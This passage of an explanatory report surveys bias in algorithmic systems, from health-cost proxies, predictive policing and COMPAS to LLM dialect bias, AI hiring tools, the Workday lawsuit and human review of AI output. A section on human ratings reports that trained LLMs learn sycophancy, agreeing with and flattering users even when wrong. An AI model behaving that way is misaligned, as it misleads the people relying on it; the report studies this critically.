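Human behaviour can also distort the label when the model isn't copying anyone's judgement. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, using cost as a proxy (a measurable substitute) for how ill the patient was.

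The software predicted costs well, but at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Black patients had unequal access to care, so health systems spent about $1,800 less a year on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A woman who couldn't take time off work to see a specialist would cost less than an equally ill woman who could, so the software would give her a lower score.

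Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores were high enough for automatic enrolment in the extra care. The researchers estimated that the share would have been 46.5% if the programme had treated equally sick patients equally. The software already left out race, and that did not prevent the problem.

Changing the label helped. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the researchers trained a model to predict costs, and 26.7% when they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

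The new label is a much closer measure of illness than spending is, but it still has some of the old problem. A chronic condition enters the record only after a clinician has diagnosed it, so patients who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are.

### Two districts with the same crime

A distorted record gets worse when the system's own decisions add to it. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police happen to have recorded 11 crimes in District A and 10 in District B. Software sends each patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and a patrol would find one crime in either district. Every patrol therefore goes to District A, and its recorded total keeps rising while District B's stays at 10.

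| Patrols so far | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |

After 100 patrols, District A appears to have 11 times as much crime. Checking the predictions against the records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because every patrol found a crime where the software predicted one.

Dividing the patrols in proportion to recorded crime is less extreme, but it doesn't reveal how crime is really divided between the districts either. District A's share starts at 52% and can settle almost anywhere between about 30% and 75%, depending on which district happens to get more of the early patrols.

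Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur, and linked the size of the problem to the real difference in crime between areas. They also found a remedy that adjusts the software's input data, not the software itself, by giving less weight to crimes found in places that police patrol often. If 90 patrols in A find 9 crimes and 10 patrols in B find 1, both districts have one crime per ten patrols. The remedy works only if B gets some patrols, which it never does in the table. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but, in the paper's model, don't remove it.

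In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea by running the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime location predictions, on Oakland's police records of drug crime from 2010. According to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked, the police records placed most drug crime in a few neighbourhoods, while estimates based on public health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the neighbourhoods they already policed most, which were disproportionately Black and Latino.

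One objection is that the health data show where drug users live, whereas police may be responding to street dealing. HRDAG answers in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not selling. It adds that the loop doesn't depend on those estimates, because extra crime found on patrol would skew even a representative record. A more serious limitation is that drug crime is close to the worst case. Burglary victims usually call the police themselves, so burglary records depend less on where officers go.

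### What happened when police used the software

Oakland never used PredPol, so the study was a simulation. The Markup (2021) later examined predictions PredPol had given to US police forces and found that they disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. The company says its algorithm uses no data on race and that this "eliminates the possibility" of civil rights violations, but the health software shows that an algorithm can be biased without such data.

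However, the pattern alone doesn't prove a feedback loop, because more residents of those neighbourhoods may have reported crimes. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles that compared days when officers followed an algorithm's predictions with days when they followed a human analyst's. The racial mix of arrests didn't differ significantly. Two of the researchers had helped to found PredPol. The analysts also worked from police records, so the trial suggests only that the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts. The mathematics of runaway feedback loops is sound, but there is much weaker evidence that one has occurred in a working police force.

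Other software rates people instead of places. Chicago police put Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no record of violence, on a list of people at risk of involvement in violent crime. He learned of it when an officer came to his door to warn him, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Some police forces stopped using predictive software for a different reason. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that Richmond and Milpitas in California ended their contracts with PredPol, and that officials in the area doubted whether predicting a crime helps prevent it.

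### Associations learned from text

LLMs learn from text that people wrote, including prejudiced text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) showed that an earlier kind of language software picked up human biases from web text. The software gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. It placed names common among white Americans closer to pleasant words than it placed names common among Black Americans. It also placed men's names closer to words about careers and women's names closer to words about family.

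Some of these associations describe the world accurately. The more closely the software linked an occupation to women, the larger the share of women who worked in it. Such a link helps predict the next word in a sentence, but it is a bad reason to prefer a man for an engineering job.

Race can affect an LLM's output even when the text never mentions it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to judge the writers of short texts in African American English and standard American English. The newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up".

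The language models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than writers of standard English. In hypothetical trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the writers of African American English and 62.1% of the writers of standard English. When the defendant was a murderer, they imposed the death sentence on 27.7% and 22.8% respectively. These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, but they don't predict real sentences, because no court decides a case on one social media post. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't explain the results.

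Newer models have the same problem. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) found that ten models linked text in both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative housing-related descriptions than text with the same meaning in standard English.

### Does medical advice change with the patient's group?

To test an LLM's medical advice for bias, researchers give it the same case many times and change only the patient's stated group. These tests have produced conflicting results. In a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, nine LLMs answered 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced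 scans more often for patients with high incomes.

Two studies from 2026 found much smaller effects of race and sex. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in March 2026. All three models changed their advice slightly in response to demographic cues. GPT-5.4's treatment recommendations for Hispanic patients, for example, were 0.052 points more invasive on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving one patient in 19 up one step. The models' diagnoses agreed hardly more often than chance, so the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race.

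Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on six cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference by race or sex after allowing for the number of comparisons. The result is less certain for opioids, where the smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. These models don't seem to have copied human clinicians' unequal treatment of pain, although GPT-2 and GPT-3 had shown differences on the same clinician-written cases.

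Chance can produce apparent bias in such tests. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports four significant racial differences among 108 comparisons of text-only models, none of them for GPT-5. Chance alone would produce about five in that many comparisons. LLMs also sometimes give different answers to the same question. In research that Young and Matthews cite, one LLM agent chose a different action in 8.7% of repeated pairs, so when an answer changes along with a patient's sex, sex may not be the cause.

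The studies used different models and tasks, which probably explains much of the conflict. Stated race seems to have little effect on current models' advice about pain or X-rays, but that doesn't show the models are unbiased in emergency triage or mental health. Social circumstances may affect their advice more than race does. Another audit cited by Young and Matthews found that LLMs harmfully changed the priority of emergency patients with a history of homelessness, drug use or psychiatric illness, but found no such effect for race.

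### What human ratings add

After an LLM has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further on human ratings. People compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the LLM to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The LLM therefore learns to give answers that raters prefer, which may not be correct or fair.

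Training a model on human ratings can suppress prejudice that raters recognise. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5 when the prompt named the group, but stayed at about −1 when only dialect revealed it.

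In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, between January and March 2026 and found a similar split. On average, the models were 3 percentage points more likely to call a person hireable if the person had a name associated with Black Americans instead of white Americans, but 31 points less likely if the person wrote in African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the kind of bias that auditors most often look for. He didn't compare models before and after such a correction, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. His dialect test also used only 15 pairs of self-introductions, though all 19 models showed a hireability gap in the same direction.

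Raters also have their own preferences, including one for answers that agree with the user. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer in 55 of 100 otherwise equal pairs. The second model will then score agreement slightly higher, and an LLM adjusted to get the highest score may agree nearly every time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

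Users reward the same behaviour. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* in which flattering answers made people trust and prefer the AI more, but left them less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. A patient who is sure he needs antibiotics may give his highest rating to a chatbot that wrongly agrees.

### A small bias that grows

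Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people to an AI and back. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image model trained on their answers classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

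To find out why the bias grew, the researchers trained the model on labels with different amounts of random error.

| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Excess of "sad" labels | Excess of "sad" answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, apart from a small bias | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| The participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a small bias | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

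When labels are random, the faces give no clue to them, so the model's best guess is always the more common label, and it chose "sad" every time. A model that reported probabilities could have given "sad" a probability of 53% and kept the bias small, just as the model of the job assessors passes on a 4-point bias unchanged. The bias grows when a system turns a small difference in probability into a yes or no, as a hospital alert or an interview cut-off does.

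New participants then judged faces alongside the biased AI. They gave each answer before seeing the AI's, yet the share of faces they called "more sad" rose from 50% before they worked with the AI to 61% in the last round. People paired with other people showed no such shift. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a person, the share in the last round was 55%, so part of the effect came from how people regard AI.

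The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%.

These effects may be weaker in a clinic, where a doctor has more than half a second and more than one source of evidence. Nobody knows how long the effects last. Accurate AI had the opposite effect in a task about moving dots, where people who worked with it made smaller errors in their own judgements.

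### When correction works and when it fails

A model's bias is easier to measure because the model applies it consistently, even though that consistency also spreads the bias. A tester can give a model the same application twice with one detail changed, whereas a human assessor might remember the first version. A known bias is also easier to remove from a model than from human assessors. In the job assessor example, adding 4 points to the model's marks for the group would reduce its mean squared error from 16 to almost nothing. If each human assessor added 4 points, their error would fall only from 80 to 64.

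But someone first has to find out that the marks are 4 points too low, using evidence that doesn't come from the assessors. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because the health records included illness as well as spending. Police have no record of drug crime that officers never saw, and employers have no record of how rejected applicants would have performed. A model trained on current employees mainly learns what kind of people the employer chose in the past.

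Even with good evidence, developers may correct only the bias they test for, as the contrast between names and dialect suggests. A correction can also stop working when the cases change, as it did in Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model.

Outsiders can't check for this bias without the data. The Markup reported in 2021 that few independent studies of predictive policing software existed because its makers had not released their raw data.

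## Is AI fairer than the people it replaces?

Outsiders can rarely check a system for bias without its data. In 2016, however, the US investigative news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores that COMPAS, the risk program in the *Loomis* case, had given 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica analysed the scores and concluded that they were biased against Black defendants, but the program's developer also analysed them and concluded that they were fair.

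### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* looked at what 7,214 defendants did in the two years after they got their scores, and treated any score above 4 as a flag.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, as a share of those with no new arrest (false-positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
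| Not flagged, as a share of those with a new arrest (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, as a share of those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on COMPAS's errors. The tool wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, and it was much more likely to miss white defendants who were later arrested again. Replying for the developer, Northpointe, in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) argued that a score is fair if it means the same thing regardless of who receives it, and a flag was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

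The two sides used different measures. One used precision, the likelihood that a defendant with a high score will be arrested again, which is what a judge who sees the score wants to know. The other used the false-positive rate, which matters to defendants who are going to stay out of trouble because it is how likely the program is to flag them.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly kept some repeat offenders in its data, which raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The true precision was therefore lower than the table suggests, but the mistake hardly changed the false-positive and miss rates that ProPublica's argument relied on.

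### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a miss rate of 35% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. Half of Group A will reoffend, compared with 30% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of those who will reoffend) | 325 | 195 |
| All flagged, if 60% of flags are correct | 542 | 325 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 130 |
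| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 19% |

Nobody chose the last row. Once the base rates, the precision and the miss rate are fixed, only one false-positive rate is possible:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1 - \text{miss rate})$$

*Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives a formula showing that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that flags people from both can't have the same precision, miss rate and false-positive rate for each. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, a given score can't correspond to the same chance of reoffending in both groups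 if the groups also have equal average scores among people who reoffend and among people who don't.

These results don't show that COMPAS was fair, or that its gap had to be so large. With a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20%, the false-positive rates in the example would be 20% and 9%, which would cut the gap from 25 points to 11. People also have to choose which measure should be equal, because mathematics can't determine it. For its welfare model, Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged.

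The base rates themselves are open to question, because they count arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

The formula also applies to judges and anyone else who sorts people into risky and safe. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave people recruited online short descriptions of Broward County defendants that didn't mention race. The recruits' pooled judgements wrongly flagged 37% of the Black defendants who had no new arrest and 27% of the white ones. For the same defendants, COMPAS wrongly flagged 40% of the Black group and 25% of the white group, and it was no more accurate overall.

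Results from volunteers reading a paragraph may not apply to judges, but judges' own record on racial fairness is poor. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) estimated that about two-thirds of the gap between New York judges' release rates for white and Black defendants remained after accounting for the defendants' actual risk. In the New York bail study's simulation, a model could reduce both crime and racial disparities, but this depends on the same assumptions about jailed defendants as the rest of the simulation.

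### The four-fifths rule

Employers can't calculate error rates like those for COMPAS, but US employment law starts with a simpler measure, the share of each group that is selected.

Guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978 compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. A ratio below four-fifths suggests adverse impact, provided the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Suppose an employer advances 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below the threshold. With 100 applicants in each group, the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test, but with 30 in each it wouldn't.

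Failing the four-fifths rule is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The employer can defend a test by showing that it measures something the job requires, and applicants can respond that another test would work as well and exclude fewer people. The rule can also miss discrimination, since an employer could reject better-qualified Black applicants and still select both groups at similar rates.

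### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to the largest set of real hiring recommendations that independent researchers have studied. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened them all, using software that was not an LLM and did not read CVs.

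Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, planning and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, on average 58% of the applicants for a position. Because a position attracted about 2,400 applications, the researchers assume that employers rejected most of the other applicants without a person looking at them.

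Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 0.90 times the highest, so pymetrics passes comfortably. But the guidelines apply to individual jobs. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, or 10.6%. The share was 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants.

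The 82 positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the first figure as a share of applicants, but the paper counts applications.) If the AI had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group for the positions with adverse impact, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

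Pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact in two ways. First, differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% and 60% for finance jobs, and each group applies equally to both, the tool recommends 60% of each group overall. Second, positions that pass can dilute those that fail. This probably happened in the pymetrics data, because many positions passed and few had adverse impact against white applicants that could offset the failures.

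The games did not collect names, schools or addresses, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Neither step was enough, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on health software that left out race.

Only 40% of applicants in the study gave their race. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants or the models were, so they can't say how many of the extra rejections were mistakes. They also lacked the employers' selection rates from before pymetrics, so the study doesn't compare the software with the recruiters it replaced. Stanford HAI's statement that these tools "increase racial bias" therefore goes further than the evidence.

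### Rejection by every employer

When many employers use the same vendor's software, an applicant whom it scores badly may be rejected by all of them. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance. If every position rejected 42% of applicants independently, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected from all the positions they applied to than chance predicts.

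The likely cause is that pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Different models often gave similar weight to the same results. In rare cases two employers shared the same model, so the second application was certain to have the same outcome as the first.

The researchers then ran 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants choosing among realistic jobs would need to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

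Few people experienced the extreme form of this problem. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people. Some of the excess would occur even without a shared vendor, because a weak candidate for one employer is often a weak candidate for another.

Bommasani and colleagues answer the second point with an earlier experiment, in which no more applicants were rejected by every employer than chance would predict. That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because the applicants were fictitious and their CVs were meant to be equally attractive, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject.

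### How human recruiters compare

To measure discrimination, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*) sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 of the largest US companies between 2019 and 2021. They assigned names at random, so only discrimination or chance could explain a difference between names. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% to 23%.

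Companies differed widely from this average. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. On average, companies treated men and women about equally, but some favoured men and others favoured women.

Older experiments found more discrimination. *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) pooled US studies since 1989. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, and the gap showed no sign of declining.

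The ratio of Black to white selection rates is about 0.92 for the large employers and 0.90 for pymetrics, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The employers' gap is discrimination because the CVs were equally good by design, whereas the pymetrics gap may or may not be, because the applicants were real people whose game results differed. Some of the 108 employers also used screening software of their own, so their ratio may not reflect human decisions alone. A pooled ratio also reveals little about discrimination, since employers that demonstrably discriminated would pass the four-fifths rule as a group.

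### Language models reading CVs

Researchers have run the same kind of experiment on LLMs, giving them identical CVs under different names. Some audits found that the models favour white men, while others found that they favour women or Black applicants.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert a CV and a job advertisement into numbers and measure how close those numbers are. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. These percentages show how often a group had an advantage, not how large the advantage was.

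Chat models give different results. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than otherwise similar candidates. The researchers estimated that this would change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points, which is similar to the effect of having a Black name when applying to the large employers.

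Several differences between the audits help to explain why they disagree.

- **Training.** The models that Wilson and Caliskan tested were built to match texts, and probably had less of the training on human ratings that can suppress or overcorrect a chat model's open prejudice.
- **Task.** Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, asked 22 chat models to choose between two candidates and then swapped the names. They chose the woman 57% of the time. When the models scored each CV alone, the advantage nearly disappeared.
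- **Context.** Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found little bias with simple instructions. It appeared when they described a real company's culture or told models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of women and Black applicants, and telling the models not to discriminate no longer reliably prevented it.
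- **The clue to the person's group.** These audits mostly changed names, and Törnberg's tests showed that names and dialect can push a model in opposite directions.

Giving women or Black applicants an advantage over others with identical CVs is also unfair, and US law protects men and white applicants from discrimination too. Most of the models in these audits are out of date. Rewording an instruction can change which group has the advantage, so an employer learns little from an audit of another company's set-up, even if both use the same model.

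### Where screening widened who was hired

The best evidence on whether AI is fairer than recruiters comes from employers that tried both.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment on white-collar hiring in which a model chose some of the interviewees. The model's candidates were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The gains came mainly from candidates recruiters tended to undervalue, such as those without an elite degree, a referral or previous experience.

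The model learned from the recruiters' decisions, so it might have copied their bias. Cowgill argues that it could correct this bias because the recruiters were inconsistent. They sometimes let unusual candidates through, and the records showed that these candidates did well. If the recruiters had rejected all such candidates, the model would have had no evidence to learn this from.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2023) examines hiring in technology. More women completed their applications when they knew AI would assess them. Human evaluators scored women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators could see the AI's scores. In some cases the share of women among the top applicants more than doubled.

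How fair a model is depends heavily on its design. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used a large US company's records to compare two models for choosing whom to interview. The first picked the applicants most like past successes, which improved the rate of successful hires but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The second gave extra credit to kinds of applicant about whom the company knew little. It did better than the company's recruiters on both quality and diversity, though only in a simulation.

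A gap in scores between groups isn't enough to condemn a test, as a study from before modern AI shows. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a retailer that introduced a computerised personality test in 1,363 stores. Minority applicants scored lower on it, but the minority share of new hires did not fall, and new employees stayed longer. Managers using informal judgement had apparently been screening out minority applicants to about the same extent.

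These studies show that AI can be fairer than recruiters, but not that it usually is. They cover few employers and don't test a current LLM, and a company that invites researchers in may be unusually careful. The non-traditional candidates in Cowgill's experiment were also not necessarily from racial minorities. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a large company where people discriminated more when they had an algorithm's recommendations than when they judged alone. An employer can find out whether its own selection becomes fairer by recording selection rates for each position before it introduces the software and comparing them with the rates afterwards.

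### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday may decide whether job applicants can challenge a vendor's software on behalf of everyone it screened. Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose and kept those based on adverse impact, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. The applicants therefore don't have to prove intent. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that in June 2026 she also kept a claim that the software uses stand-ins, such as gaps in employment history, that could harm people who have been ill. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age claims.

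The federal government is unlikely to bring such a case itself. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the agencies that enforce civil rights law to stop relying on adverse impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. But the order doesn't prevent private lawsuits like Mobley's.

The parties now disagree about who can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to certify a class action that also covers race, sex and disability and could include millions of people. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the age group. She had not ruled on either request by 12 November and has scheduled a hearing on the class action for March 2027, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta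 discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

The case concerns three features of Workday's software. One compares the skills on a CV with those in the advertisement, another grades how well an application fits the job, and the third searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the applicants argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether that design harms protected groups. Workday replies that each employer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, that most customers never used the skills comparison, and that nobody has shown its tools assessed most applications. It denies discriminating and says the tools assess applicants only on their qualifications.

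In the pymetrics study, adverse impact varied widely between positions even though one vendor built every model. This supports Workday's argument that there may be no common answer. It also helps the other side, because a good overall ratio across Workday's customers would not rule out adverse impact at individual employers.

If Workday wins, the people who joined the age claim could still sue separately, but the applicants told the court that the cost and complexity of the case would make that unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Each person would start with only a record of their own rejections and would need the employers' data on thousands of other applicants to show adverse impact.

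## Do human reviewers catch AI's mistakes?

A human reviewer protects people from an AI's mistakes only if she can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. An employer whose screening software is biased can say that a recruiter checks its recommendations, and hospitals and police forces offer similar assurances. Researchers have tested whether radiologists, judges, teachers and people screening CVs can spot an AI's mistakes, with very different results.

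### A test for review

Human review helps only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. If a reviewer corrects 30% of those mistakes but wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct answers, she fixes 30 cases and spoils 45, so the total number of errors rises to 115.

| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
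| Overrides | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Errors after review | 70 | 45 | 115 |

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes but changes 45 correct answers to wrong ones. There are then 115 errors after review instead of 100. To avoid increasing the total, she could change no more than 30 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones, or 3.3%.

Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot, allow a quicker test. Review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 30 of 75 (40%) are right. A hospital can run this test by asking independent experts to judge only the cases where the reviewer overrode the AI. The test doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewer let through (70 in the example), and it counts a missed clot and a false alarm as equally bad.

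Scepticism alone isn't enough. A reviewer who overrode one answer in ten at random would correct 10 mistakes and spoil 90 correct answers.

### Trusting too much and too little

Reviewers can miss an AI's mistakes because they trust its suggestions too much, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been harder to grade, but that probably wouldn't explain such a large drop.

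Training doesn't fully prevent reviewers from being misled by AI's mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers planted serious errors in the AI's suggestions, and that group scored significantly lower. The trial can't show whether physicians without the course would have done worse.

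People also reject good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites an experiment in which 227 radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The Kenyan clinical officers, who fully followed only about a fifth of their tool's red alerts, may have made the same mistake. One cause is that people who see an algorithm make an error lose confidence in it faster than in a person who makes the same error, as *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found.

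In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people responded too little to AI predictions in general, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The same people also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

Rare mistakes are one of several conditions that make automation bias more likely. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Someone reviewing a very accurate AI is in a similar position, because she sees hundreds of correct answers for every wrong one.

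*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier research, concluded that both experts and beginners monitor automated systems poorly when they have other tasks to do. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found in experiments that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

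### Teachers and harsh marks

The direction of a mistake matters too. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score and told them the score came from either an AI or a human colleague. The teachers then gave their own mark.

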